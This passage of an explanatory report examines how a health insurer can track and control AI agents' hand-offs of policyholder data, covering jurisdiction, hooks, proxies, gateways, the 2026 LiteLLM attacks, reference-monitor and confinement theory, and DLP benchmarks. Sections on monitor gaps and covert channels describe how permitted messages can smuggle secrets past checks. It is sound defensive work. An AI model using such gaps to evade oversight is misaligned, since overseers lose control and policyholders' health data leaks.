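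Legal control, meaning which governments can give orders to the company holding the data, is a separate matter. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider may have to hand over data in its possession or control, wherever the data is stored. The EDPB acknowledges that a processor working inside the EEA may also be subject to another country's law.

In each arrangement below, the insurer's letter is on a server in Frankfurt:

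| Arrangement | Transfer out of the EEA? | Could a US order reach the letter? |
|---|---|---|
| German company runs the model in Frankfurt, with no access from abroad | No | Unlikely, unless the company is subject to US law |
| US company's German branch runs the model in Frankfurt, with no access from abroad | No, as long as the data stays there | Yes |
| Model runs in Frankfurt, and a US contractor can read the logs | Probably | Yes |
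| Model runs in Virginia | Yes | Yes |

Many customers who buy European hosting have the second arrangement in mind. It is better than the fourth because it keeps routine processing under European rules and spares the insurer a transfer assessment for every letter. However, the data remains within reach of American law.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, in the CNPD's text, a foreign court judgment or official order for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, although other grounds for transfer may still apply. The provider can therefore face an American order to disclose data that a European rule forbids it to disclose.

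A contract can't remove the conflict. Some suppliers promise to follow the customer's instructions unless a law or government order requires otherwise. The EDPB says such a clause doesn't in itself breach Article 28, but it also doesn't release a processor from the GDPR or turn a foreign order into an instruction from the customer. The EDPB adds that the processor still has to decide whether to comply with the order or face the consequences of refusing, so the insurer doesn't make that decision.

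Encryption helps protect stored files if only the insurer holds the key, but it helps much less with inference, which ordinarily needs readable text. An insurer that wants to rule out American orders altogether would have to choose a provider outside American jurisdiction, which might mean using a weaker model. A US authority is unlikely ever to want the file on a knee operation, and most insurers could reasonably accept that risk. But they should not tell policyholders that European hosting makes foreign access impossible.

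### Rules outside the GDPR

The insurer also has to follow the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a financial-sector law that has applied to banks and most private insurers since January 2025. Their contracts with technology suppliers must state the countries or regions where services, including subcontracted ones, run and where data is processed and stored. Suppliers must give notice before they change those locations. For services that support critical or important functions, the contract must also say whether the supplier may subcontract and on what conditions. The insurer therefore has a reason to insist on named regions even when the GDPR would permit a transfer.

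In the United States, a Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 limits access to bulk sensitive data about Americans by "countries of concern", including China and Russia, and by people and companies linked to them. For health data, bulk means records on more than 10,000 people, and the rule applies even if the records are encrypted or de-identified. The rule bans some deals and allows others, including many supplier contracts, only under security requirements. Because ownership counts as well as location, the rule can cover a model host in a third country if a Chinese company owns half of it. An American hospital group that checked only the server's location could miss this.

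HIPAA, the American health privacy law, is less demanding than the GDPR about chains of subcontractors. A company that handles patient data for a hospital or health insurer is a "business associate" and needs a contract with that hospital or insurer. If the company passes the data to a subcontractor, the subcontractor also becomes a business associate and must accept the same restrictions. But the hospital needs no contract with the subcontractor. Unlike the GDPR, HIPAA also doesn't give the hospital a right to approve or reject the subcontractor beforehand, so a hospital that wants that right has to negotiate it.

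The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess risks or set prices for individuals in health insurance. These systems must record events automatically and allow effective human oversight, and the organisations using them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. An agent that only extracts billing codes and books scans is probably not high-risk, but it would be if it also helped to set premiums. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like insurance pricing, so the insurer should check which date is in force. Even if the duties are delayed, the GDPR already requires the insurer to know who receives policyholders' data and to document where it goes.

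## Where can a hand-off be intercepted, and what can be seen there?

To document where policyholders' data goes, the insurer must be able to read hand-offs somewhere along the way. Interception means reading or stopping a hand-off at a point it must pass through. The insurer can try this inside the agent program, at the exit from its machines or network, and at a gateway. It can also read the logs that a model provider or product vendor keeps, but by then the data has been sent.

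| Interception point | Destination | Content | Model name | Who asked | What never reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check inside the agent program | The subagent, tool or command, but not always the company behind it | What the agent wrote for this call | Only if the call names a model | The subagent | Whatever a tool sends once it is running; agents in products where the insurer can't install the check |
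| Proxy at the exit | The server's name | The whole request, if the proxy decrypts it and knows the format | Usually, after decryption | The machine or signed-in employee, rarely the subagent | Models on the same machine; traffic inside a vendor's cloud; a remote agent's onward calls |
| Gateway | The provider, and the region if the gateway picks it | The whole request and the answer | The model requested | Whoever holds the key the agent used | The same as for the proxy, plus any call made without the gateway |
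| Vendor's logs | Whatever the vendor records | Sometimes | Usually | The customer's account, perhaps the employee | Models on the insurer's machines; other companies' onward calls |

### A check inside the agent program

Many agent programs let an organisation run its own check before each tool call. Claude Code calls these checks hooks. When the model issues a tool call, the program pauses and passes the details to the hook, which is often a short script. According to Anthropic, the hook can allow the call, deny it, refer it to the user, defer it or rewrite its input. The insurer's hook could remove the policyholder's name from the invoice job before the smaller model receives it.

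At this point an overseer can still tell which agent is trying to do what. Claude Code's hooks also run inside subagents, and Anthropic includes the subagent's ID in the information passed to the hook. Once a subagent's call reaches the network, it may look just like the orchestrator's.

Other toolkits cover less. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer, and tool checks only on the tools a developer attached them to. In a chain of three agents, the input and output checks would miss everything the middle agent received or wrote. In OpenAI's Python toolkit, tool checks also don't cover hand-offs, because hand-offs run through separate code. OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that acts on the outside world.

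A hook receives the agent's call but not everything that follows from it. If the claims agent runs a script on a scanned invoice, the hook receives the command, but the address where the script uploads the scan may appear only in the script's code. Similarly, if the agent calls a translation tool that uses a language model, the hook receives the call to the tool but may not receive the tool's call to the model.

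A hook defined only in the settings file in an employee's home folder also won't run in Claude Code's cloud sessions, which don't read that file. Administrators can instead put hooks in centrally managed settings, where employees can't switch them off. The insurer can't do this for the service that drafts its letters or for the clinic's agent.

If a Claude Code hook depends on a tool server that isn't connected, Claude Code reports an error and proceeds with the call. For security work, OpenAI recommends refusing the action if the review times out or is unavailable. Refusing is also better for health data, since a stalled claim does less harm than an unchecked disclosure. For strict prohibitions, Anthropic recommends Claude Code's permission system over hooks, because the filter that decides whether a hook runs is "best-effort".

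Some hooks create another hand-off. Claude Code can send the details of a call to a Claude model for a verdict, so checking whether one model may receive the invoice can send the invoice to another.

### A proxy at the machine's or network's exit

A message to an outside model has to leave the machine, and an organisation can force all outgoing traffic through a proxy. Nearly all of this traffic is encrypted, but the proxy can usually read the server's name without decrypting it, which is enough to enforce an allowlist of servers. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to read the message or the model's name, and one server may offer many models.

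To read more, the organisation installs its own root certificate on its machines, so that they trust the proxy as if it were the real destination. The proxy decrypts each message, inspects it, and encrypts it again for the model service. Some programs accept only the service's own certificate and refuse to connect through the proxy. The organisation must exempt these programs from inspection or do without them.

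Decrypted traffic still needs interpreting. Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban* (2025) describes how the company's commercial proxy matches a request to a known application and action, such as sending a prompt to ChatGPT. The proxy then extracts the prompt, the response and a conversation ID, which lets an investigator reconstruct the whole exchange. Responses arrive in fragments that the software has to reassemble. AI websites often use undocumented interfaces, so the vendor needs to know each one's format. At launch, the feature covered the web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. If an agent calls an obscure translation service, a proxy like this might have only raw text to search.

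Decrypting traffic to inspect it can also make the connection less secure. The employee's program no longer checks the real service's certificate, so it depends on the proxy to check it properly and to encrypt the outgoing connection strongly. In *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017), Durumeric and colleagues tested popular interception products and found that nearly all of them made connections less secure, and that many introduced severe vulnerabilities. Those products are now almost a decade old, so the results are weak evidence about any particular proxy on sale today. But programs still depend on the proxy in the same way, so the insurer should test the outgoing connections of any proxy it buys.

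Inspecting a prompt can itself involve running a model on it. Cloudflare sorts prompts by topic with several models, including Llama 3 70B, and runs those models on its own network so that no further vendor receives the text. But Cloudflare would still be running models on policyholders' health data, so the insurer would need a processor contract with Cloudflare and would have to find out where the inspection takes place.

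A hand-off to a model on the same machine doesn't go through the proxy. This is the least worrying gap, because the data stays on that machine. Copilot's call to Claude, which never crosses the insurer's network, is a bigger gap.

### A gateway that alone holds the keys

Most commercial model services require a key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. The insurer can give these keys only to a gateway and give each agent a separate key that works only at the gateway. The agent then addresses its requests to the gateway, which can read them without a substitute certificate and opens its own connection to the provider.

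The gateway receives the complete request in a documented format, including the model's name and the full context. The context includes anything a subagent has gathered, such as the surgeon's report, even if it never appears in the main conversation.

According to Databricks' *How can AI agents delegate tasks to other agents safely?*, the company's gateway controls access, limits the rate of requests, filters inputs and outputs, manages credentials and keeps an audit trail. A separate tracing tool records each retrieval, tool call and exchange between agents. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and the end-to-end record it promises covers agents that run on its platform, so it wouldn't extend to the clinic's agents.

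A gateway can link a request to a person only if the agents identify that person. If all the insurer's agents share one key, every log entry points to "the claims system". The Agentic AI Foundation's *What agents look like when the data can't leave the building* (2026) suggests running each call under the identity of the person who requested it, where an organisation needs that accountability. The article says the component that vouches for those identities should be "small, single-purpose, and boring", because it becomes the most sensitive part of the system: it could make work run as any user.

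Withholding keys doesn't stop calls that need no key, or calls from tools that come with their own, so the insurer also has to block other model services at the network exit. The gateway is then the only direct route from the insurer's agents to an outside model.

### When the gateway is the target

A gateway keeps many keys in one place and handles a good deal of sensitive text, which makes it an attractive target. For example, LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway and programming library, was attacked twice in 2026.

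On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which Python developers install software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both had malicious code in the gateway's server file. The code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, which often hold keys to model services, and sent what it found to the attackers. LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner used in its build process.

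LiteLLM says the packages were online for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's timing is probably more reliable because PyPI carried out the quarantine, and because LiteLLM itself told anyone who had upgraded during a window of more than five hours to check their systems. The download count overstates the number of victims, since automated systems may install the same package many times. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

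A further attack in October used a key that LiteLLM had exposed in May, when it accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal agent platform. LiteLLM noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key, as Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. The attacker used the key to obtain an access token with an owner's rights over LiteLLM's code, and published a malicious release on 21 October. In LiteLLM's other internal systems, the attacker looked mainly for keys to model services. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's estimate of 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to find out which AI models they gave access to. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed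 a breach when Martin wrote, five days after the release.

These accounts report the theft of credentials but not of prompts. Malicious code inside a running gateway could read the prompts too, and at the insurer those would include surgeons' reports.

PyPI recommends fixing the exact version of each package and waiting, for example, three days before installing a new release. Either measure would have kept out the malicious PyPI packages in both attacks, since each was online for only a few hours. Urgent security fixes need an exception. In March, customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs, were protected because the image used fixed versions. Wang reports that in October the malicious release also reached the container registries, so using the image was no longer a reliable protection.

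The insurer is probably still better off with a gateway. Without one, every machine that runs an agent would hold provider keys that the same malware could steal, and the insurer would have more places to search and more keys to replace.

### The logs of the provider or vendor

For the decision letter, the vendors' logs are the only evidence the insurer can get of what Claude received. Microsoft and Anthropic decide what those logs contain and how long to keep them, within the limits of their contracts. Before it signs, the insurer should therefore settle whether the logs record the model, region and employee, or only that someone used Copilot.

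Logs from several companies are also hard to join. Cloudflare's conversation ID can connect the messages in one chat, and Claude Code's subagent ID can connect one subagent's tool calls. To trace a claim from its orchestrator to the clinic, the insurer would have to agree on a shared reference number with the clinic, and both would have to record it.

A full log is a new store of personal data, often including unneeded fields like those AgentLeak found in system logs. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that each copy of the data is one more thing that has to be secured and that "someone can subpoena".

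Yet the insurer needs some record to tell a policyholder who received their data. A sensible compromise is to keep a short record of the time, claim number, agent, recipient, model, region and names of the documents sent for as long as such questions may arise. The full text can go into an encrypted store and be kept for a much shorter time. Cloudflare encrypts logged prompts with a public key the customer supplies, so it can't read the stored log, although its software processes the readable text during inspection.

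### What a dependable monitor needs

Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) set out the theory behind this kind of control. The report, from a panel advising the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could safely share a computer, proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The list can be a grid with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. The insurer's grid would have agents in the rows and destinations in the columns.

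Anderson sets three requirements:

1. Nobody can tamper with the monitor, since a program that can alter it can switch off its own restrictions.
2. The system always invokes it. Any program that may skip the check becomes part of the security system and has to meet the same standards.
3. It is small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The report applies these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. The whole operating system, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too large to verify as the monitor, and testers had broken into it several times.

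The same mistake is easy to make with agent systems. A hook often runs on the same machine as the agent, so the insurer has to make sure that the agent can't change the hook or its settings. A gateway that connects to a hundred models is a large program that changes often, and nobody can fully verify a proxy that uses language models to judge text. A plain network rule on a separate machine, which lets agents connect only to a short list of addresses, fits Anderson's requirements best. Keeping that rule separate from content inspection makes sense, so that a fault in the inspection doesn't open the network.

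Testing alone can't show that such a monitor works. Anderson notes that if testers fail to break in, the only safe conclusion is that the system's security is unknown. The panel also identified a problem in networks, where computers accepted one another's messages on the questionable assumption that the other machine was secure. The insurer makes a similar assumption whenever it sends data to the clinic's agent.

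### Why a permitted message can carry a secret

A reference monitor controls which programs can use which data, but it has much less control over what a program does with data it legitimately has. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. The customer can tell from wrong output that the program did its job badly, but generally won't notice if it leaks the data.

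Lampson looked for every route by which information could escape. Some were obvious, such as files and messages. Others were legitimate outputs meant for another purpose, such as the bill for the service, or side effects that nobody meant as communication, such as the load on the computer. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every route in a system of even moderate complexity.

Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson calls it "quite impractical", because a useful program has to call other programs. He therefore proposes that if a confined program calls one that the customer doesn't trust, the called program must be confined too. Companies can't enforce this rule on each other's agents. The insurer can confine its own claims agent, but it can't confine the clinic's agent or any calendar service it uses, so the insurer has to trust them or send them less data.

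Lampson also saw that a customer who can't close a channel can narrow it. Restricting the bill's format could limit it to conveying a few bits or tens of bits. The insurer can do the same with requests to the clinic. If ordinary software fills in the policyholder's name, and the agent may choose only one of 16 scan types and one of 64 appointment slots, it can produce 16 × 64 = 1,024 different requests. Its choices can then carry at most 10 bits of information per request, which is too little for the surgeon's report, whereas a free-text paragraph could hold the whole diagnosis. Repeated requests and their timing could still add a little.

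### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a violation. The result covers firewalls and reference monitors, and applies equally to gateways and hooks that work this way. Replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one, as a hook does when it rewrites a call, makes no material difference.

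A run is one sequence of steps, and a program has a set of possible runs. Let p be a test that a single run passes or fails. A monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

1. It judges each run by itself. A program complies exactly when p(σ) is true for every possible run σ.
2. A failure is final. If p(τ) is false for a partial run τ, it stays false however the run continues.
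3. A failure shows up in finite time. If p(σ) is false, it is already false after some finite number of steps, so there is a moment at which to stop the program.

Policies of this kind are called safety properties, which require that some specified bad thing never happens. One example is "No agent connects to a server that isn't on the list." The forbidden step is visible in a single run, and nothing that happens later can undo it. If every path out of the insurer's systems passes through a monitor that meets Anderson's requirements, the insurer can be sure that its agents reach no unlisted destination directly. It can't be sure where the data goes after that, because a listed server may pass it on.

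"No secret influences this message" is not a safety property. Suppose a booking request has one field, urgent or routine, and the secret is whether the policyholder has had cancer. An agent that marks every request urgent reveals nothing about the secret, and neither does one that marks every request routine. Together, these two agents can produce all four combinations of medical history and urgency, so a monitor that allows both agents has to accept all four.

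But the monitor must then also accept an agent that writes "urgent" for people who have had cancer and "routine" for everyone else. That agent reveals whether the person has had cancer every time, yet each of its runs is identical to a run of a harmless agent. It differs only in what it would have written if the medical history had been different, and nobody can learn that by watching one run.

A monitor can enforce a rule that no message contains a particular policy number, because it can search for the number, but it can't enforce a rule that no message conveys anything about the policyholder's health. Software that searches for sensitive text works on the first kind of rule, though its accuracy varies widely. Even a perfect search for listed words would let through "urgent", which could hint at the policyholder's health.

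The usual workaround is to enforce a stricter rule. Schneider's example is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and blocks every message in the second. In the insurer's case, an agent that had opened the surgeon's report could no longer write to the clinic, so it couldn't pass on anything from the report, but it couldn't book the scan either. Schneider warns that stricter rules also forbid harmless behaviour, and in the extreme case forbid everything. Labels on individual pieces of data can make such rules more selective, but the labels have to be part of the agent system itself.

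Basin and colleagues (2012) refined this theory by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The insurer can prevent its own agent from sending the surgeon's report to the clinic. If the clinic's agent forwards a report it has already received, the insurer can at most find out afterwards, and only if the clinic keeps a record and shares it.

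## How well does data loss prevention catch sensitive text on its way to a model?

An allowlist limits where a message may go, while data loss prevention (DLP) software checks what the message contains. The insurer needs both, because an approved company can still receive the wrong data. *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a survey, commissioned by the security vendor BlackFog, of 400 security decision-makers at large British and American companies. Of the organisations that had experienced an incident, 77% said a company-approved AI tool was involved.

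Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of sensitive messages that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) recommends reporting the two kinds of error separately, because a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time while a miss lets sensitive data out.

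### How the software decides

Data loss prevention software traditionally looks for patterns. A German bank account number in international format (an IBAN) is "DE" followed by 20 digits, and the software can search for that shape. Other strings may have the same shape by accident, so the software also runs a checksum. It moves the first four characters to the end, turns the letters into numbers and divides the result by 97. A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1, and only about one random string in 97 does the same. The checksum on payment cards is weaker, and about one random number in ten passes it.

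Many identifiers have no useful checksum, so detectors also look at the surrounding words. Hsu and Berlin's 2026 paper on detecting personally identifiable information (PII), *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, explains that an email address is usually recognisable from its format alone, but a plain run of digits needs a nearby mention of banking or payments before it counts as an account number. Patterns are much less help with a diagnosis, which has no fixed format. The insurer could search for the names of diseases, but that would miss "has struggled with his mood since 2019".

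Exact matching compares outgoing text with records the organisation already holds. The insurer would load its policy numbers, names and bank details into the DLP software, which can store them as scrambled codes and check each message for a match. This produces few false alarms for long, distinctive numbers but more for common surnames. It also misses a policy number that an agent has shortened to its last four digits.

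Another method relies on document labels. A person or program marks the surgeon's report as confidential, and the DLP software blocks files that carry the mark. This only protects files that have been found and marked. According to TechTarget's *DLP in the GenAI Era*, organisations in a 2025 survey had on average discovered 56% of their sensitive data and classified 40% of what they had discovered, which suggests that roughly 22% of their sensitive data was classified. The label also ordinarily doesn't carry over when an agent reads the report and describes it in a message, because the message is new text.

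A trained classifier learns from examples in which people or models have marked the sensitive passages. Many classifiers do entity recognition, which means finding items such as names, places and account numbers in text. Hsu and Berlin's detector, built at Cisco, has two parts that share one small language model. One scores whether a category, such as passport numbers, appears anywhere in the message, and the other scores each word or word fragment. The detector reports a passport number only if both scores are high enough. The operator sets the thresholds, and lowering them catches more sensitive text but raises more false alarms.

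Finally, an organisation can ask a language model to judge the message. The model can detect that the sentence about mood discloses a health condition, even though none of its words are on a list. AgentLeak, El Yagoubi and colleagues' benchmark of leaks between agents, used a small model to score how closely a message matched a protected fact, and counted a leak when the score exceeded 0.72.

*Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that working systems often combine pattern matching, entity recognition and classifiers, and that the use of language models as judges is growing. Such judges may still be rare in ordinary companies. Netskope, which sells controls that evaluate content by its meaning, published a survey of 1,253 people in which only 8% said they had such controls (*AI Risk and Readiness Report*, 2026, German edition).

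### What companies say about their DLP

*DLP in the AI Era*, published in October 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 433 IT and security professionals. Among those who had experienced a data loss, only 16% said data loss prevention (DLP) had blocked their most significant incident before the data left.

DLP's true block rate could be much higher than 16%, because that figure is a share of companies that reported a data loss, not of attempts to send out sensitive files. Suppose DLP stops 990 of a company's 1,000 attempts. Few people at the company would call those 990 data losses, so the company reports the worst of the other ten in the survey. It then counts against DLP, although its software stopped 99% of the attempts. A company whose software stopped everything might report no loss, and so would not be in the group. The true rate could also be lower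 than 16%, since nobody reports a loss they never noticed.

The survey's sponsor, Jazz Security, also has an interest in a low figure for existing products because it sells a DLP product that doesn't use rules. In an advertisement on the survey's page, Jazz calls the rule-based approach "broken". The Cloud Security Alliance says its sponsors have no editing rights over its research.

Respondents to the survey also picked generative AI more often than any other route as a risk for data leaving the organisation, yet only 29% could routinely produce a report of the sensitive data sent to generative AI tools over 30 days. This result is more useful to the insurer because people are more likely to know whether they can run a report than what share of leaks their software stops. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), a vendor's survey of 459 respondents, similarly found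 that 27% could produce a complete record of AI activity within one business day.

Complaints about false alarms from data loss prevention are older than generative AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Nearly One Third of Organizations Are Struggling to Manage Cumbersome Data Loss* (2023) describes a Netskope-sponsored survey from late 2022 with 2,673 responses. Respondents' main problems included difficult management (29%) and too many false positives (19%).

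Enterprise Strategy Group's *Reinventing Data Loss Prevention* (Thiemann and Marsh, 2025) reports a survey of 370 North American professionals. In it, 92% of organisations called it important to cut the noise from DLP alerts, and 72% found their DLP hard to administer. Thiemann and Marsh add that pattern rules can break easily and take a lot of maintenance. The 19% came from respondents naming their main problems, while the 92% came from respondents saying whether an improvement would matter, and few people would say it didn't. The two figures therefore don't show that false alarms became five times as common.

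The only figure for false alarms themselves comes from a separate survey of 100 American security and IT managers, which MIND (2025), another DLP vendor, released with Enterprise Strategy Group. Respondents said 47% of the alerts they inspected within 24 hours were false positives. This figure is based on the managers' own estimates and doesn't cover alerts that nobody inspected within that time.

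False alarms also weaken enforcement. The Cloud Security Alliance's 2026 survey lists false positives and business pressure as its main limits. At the insurer, for example, a rule could block a harmless claims letter, the policyholder could complain, and a manager could ask the security team to switch the rule from blocking to recording. After a few such requests, the DLP software would still run but wouldn't block anything. Something similar may explain why, in Kiteworks' results, about 64% of respondents' organisations ran AI in production but only 27% used technical controls to enforce DLP rules made for it.

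These are all opinion surveys. They are decent evidence that DLP is tiresome to run, but weak evidence of how much it catches, because nobody compared what the software flagged with what the messages contained.

### Has anyone measured it directly?

In a proper field trial, testers would plant known test records in a company's live traffic, count how many the DLP software flagged, and read a random sample of the messages it let through. Nobody appears to have published such a trial for a commercial product. The insurer could run a small one itself, using invented policyholders, and would learn more from it than from any of the surveys.

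In the nearest published test, *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025) used 66 anonymised real-world tables with 2,061 columns, each marked by hand as sensitive or not. They ran Google Cloud DLP, a commercial service, and Presidio, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft. They report a recall of 63% for such tools and 94% for their own method.

Their method uses a language model first to identify the type of data in a column, such as addresses, and then to decide from the whole table whether that data is sensitive. For example, patients' addresses are sensitive, but hospitals' addresses usually aren't. Google's tool and Presidio skip the second step and treat every match as sensitive, so they also raise more false alarms.

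A column repeats the same kind of value many times under a heading, which should make the value easier to recognise than a single mention in a paragraph an agent wrote. The 63% is therefore probably higher than the rate for hand-offs.

### Tests on running text

Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, built a benchmark of 13,427 invented records in 25 languages, including emails, support tickets and chat transcripts. They marked 51 types of personal data and sorted them by sensitivity. The most sensitive group includes health, religion, sexual orientation and criminal offences, which the GDPR singles out for protection, and dates of birth. They then ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records:

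| Detector | How it works | Recall on the most sensitive data | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns and entity recognition | 0.07 | 0.195 |
| GLiNER | Trained model that looks for any types the user lists | 0.42 | 0.320 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Trained classifier with eight broad categories | 0.57 | 0.512 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model following instructions | 0.74 | 0.597 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Language model following instructions | 0.77 | 0.636 |

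F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a detector's flags that are right, and 1 is a perfect score.

Presidio found 23% of the least sensitive items, such as cities and job titles, but only 7% of the most sensitive. An insurer that judged Presidio by its average would overestimate how well it catches the data that most needs protecting. The other four did best on the most sensitive group. Presidio also found only 2% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an identity number, while GPT-4.1 found 78% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Agents that summarise documents may well produce many partial mentions.

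The comparison somewhat understates what Presidio can do. Users can add their own rules, and an insurer that had spent a year doing so would get better results than the version in the test. The comparison may also overstate how well the language models would do in practice. Vats and colleagues point out that invented text tends to state a religion or an illness in plain, distinctive words, and real claims files are messier. Two human annotators also often disagreed about how sensitive an item was, so the boundary of the top group is uncertain. On the other hand, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are well behind the best models of December 2026, which would probably do better. None of these doubts seems large enough to explain the whole gap between 7% and 77%.

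Hsu and Berlin ran a narrower test under stricter conditions. Their detector covers 12 kinds of structured identifier, such as card, passport and tax numbers. Because a detector that flags everything has perfect recall, they limited false alarms before measuring recall. They ran each detector on 100,000 real conversations between people and a chatbot, and set its threshold for each category so that at most 0.1% of conversations triggered a false alarm in that category. They then measured recall on two sets of synthetic text.

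On the multilingual dataset, their detector found 97.6% of the texts with card numbers and 85.4% of those with tax numbers. NVIDIA's version of GLiNER, which is three times the size, found 68.5% and 63.7%. For card, social security and tax numbers combined in German, their detector found 98.9% and NVIDIA's found 61.5%.

These results depend heavily on what counts as, say, a passport number. The original labels in that data marked "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing one. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel the texts under written definitions, which count a number as a passport number only if something in the text indicates that it is one. The same output from their detector on the same texts caught 92.3% of social security numbers under the new labels and 23.7% under the original ones. They trained the detector on their own definitions, which gives it an advantage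 under the new labels. Still, the new labels look more sensible. Two other language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, reviewed a sample of the disputed cases in five categories and agreed with the new labels about 70% of the time.

This kind of detector seems fast enough, since it handled about 60 texts a second on one graphics card. Hsu and Berlin suggest using it to scan all traffic and sending only the suspicious messages to a slower, more expensive check. That works well for identifiers but would work badly for the insurer's health data, because the first scan looks for numbers and would never pass on the sentence about the policyholder's mood. The test also had no comparable data for three of the twelve categories, including patient numbers and bank account numbers.

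The 0.1% limit applies to each category separately. With all 12 switched on, up to 1.2% of harmless conversations could raise a false alarm.

Both tests measure whether a detector finds personal data, but nearly every hand-off in a claims department legitimately contains some. The clinic needs the policyholder's name to book the scan, so a perfect detector of names would flag every booking. The insurer also has to consider who is receiving the data and for what job, so that the clinic can get the name but not the old depression diagnosis.

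### AgentLeak's comparison

The comparison by El Yagoubi and colleagues comes closest to this problem, because it uses text from agents at work, and AgentLeak counts a field as leaked only if the task didn't need it. They ran four kinds of detection on 1,000 segments of text:

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search for planted markers | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Markers, patterns and entity recognition | 18.0% | 0.2% |
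| Language model as judge | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All of these together | 93.4% | 4.8% |

The jump is large because 82% of the leaks the full pipeline detected conveyed sensitive information without a fixed string to match, as a paraphrased diagnosis does. An agent that writes a hand-off in its own words will often leak information this way without trying to hide anything.

The first method's 8% recall depends on how many unique markers the researchers planted among the sensitive values and how many of those the agents copied, because the method searches only for the markers. The figure therefore doesn't show how well pattern matching works in general. The method is more like exact matching against known records, and like exact matching, it raised no false alarms but missed anything an agent had rephrased.

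The low false-positive rate in the second row, 0.2%, is uncertain because it appears to reflect a single false alarm. The published precision and recall imply that about half of the 1,000 segments contained leaks, which leaves about 500 harmless ones. With one false alarm in 500, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.1%.

The last two rows are also slightly odd. If the full pipeline flags whatever any of its parts flags, adding parts can't reduce false alarms, yet its false-alarm rate is lower than the judge's alone. Elsewhere the paper gives 4.8% for the judge, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. Either way, the judge wrongly flags roughly one harmless segment in 20.

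The researchers set the judge's threshold on English text and warn that other languages may need a different one, which is the most practical caveat for a German insurer.

### A day at the insurer

A detector's usefulness depends on how common forbidden data is in the traffic it inspects. Suppose the insurer's agents make 200,000 hand-offs a day and 1% of them carry data the recipient shouldn't have. Then 2,000 hand-offs are forbidden and 198,000 are harmless.

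If *r* is the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the share of hand-offs that are forbidden, the share of alerts that are right is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The table applies AgentLeak's rates to this traffic. The middle row uses a stricter threshold for the judge, 0.85 instead of 0.72. On a small calibration set, this change lowered the judge's false-positive rate to 1.2% and its recall to 78.7%.

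| Method | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and entity recognition | 360 | 1,640 | 396 | 48% |
| Judge with a strict threshold | 1,574 | 426 | 2,376 | 40% |
| Full pipeline | 1,868 | 132 | 9,504 | 16% |

In AgentLeak's test, 95% of the full pipeline's alerts were correct. With the same error rates, only 16% would be correct at the insurer, because half of the test segments contained a leak and only one in a hundred of the insurer's hand-offs does. A vendor's advertised 95% precision may be accurate for its test set even if its detector would give the insurer more than 9,000 false alarms a day.

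If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alert, the full pipeline's 11,372 alerts take about 379 hours, a full day's work for 47 people. The first method's alerts need only about three people, but it misses more than four out of five forbidden hand-offs. Nearly half of its alerts are right, close to the share that managers in MIND's survey reported for their own software. The similarity is probably a coincidence, but it suggests the example isn't wildly unrealistic.

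Blocking every flagged hand-off automatically would mean reviewers didn't have to check them, but it would also stop 9,504 legitimate pieces of work a day. An agent might recover by trying again with less data, in which case a false alarm would delay the work by only a few seconds and wouldn't need a person's attention. Where the agent can't recover, someone at the insurer will ask for the rule to be relaxed.

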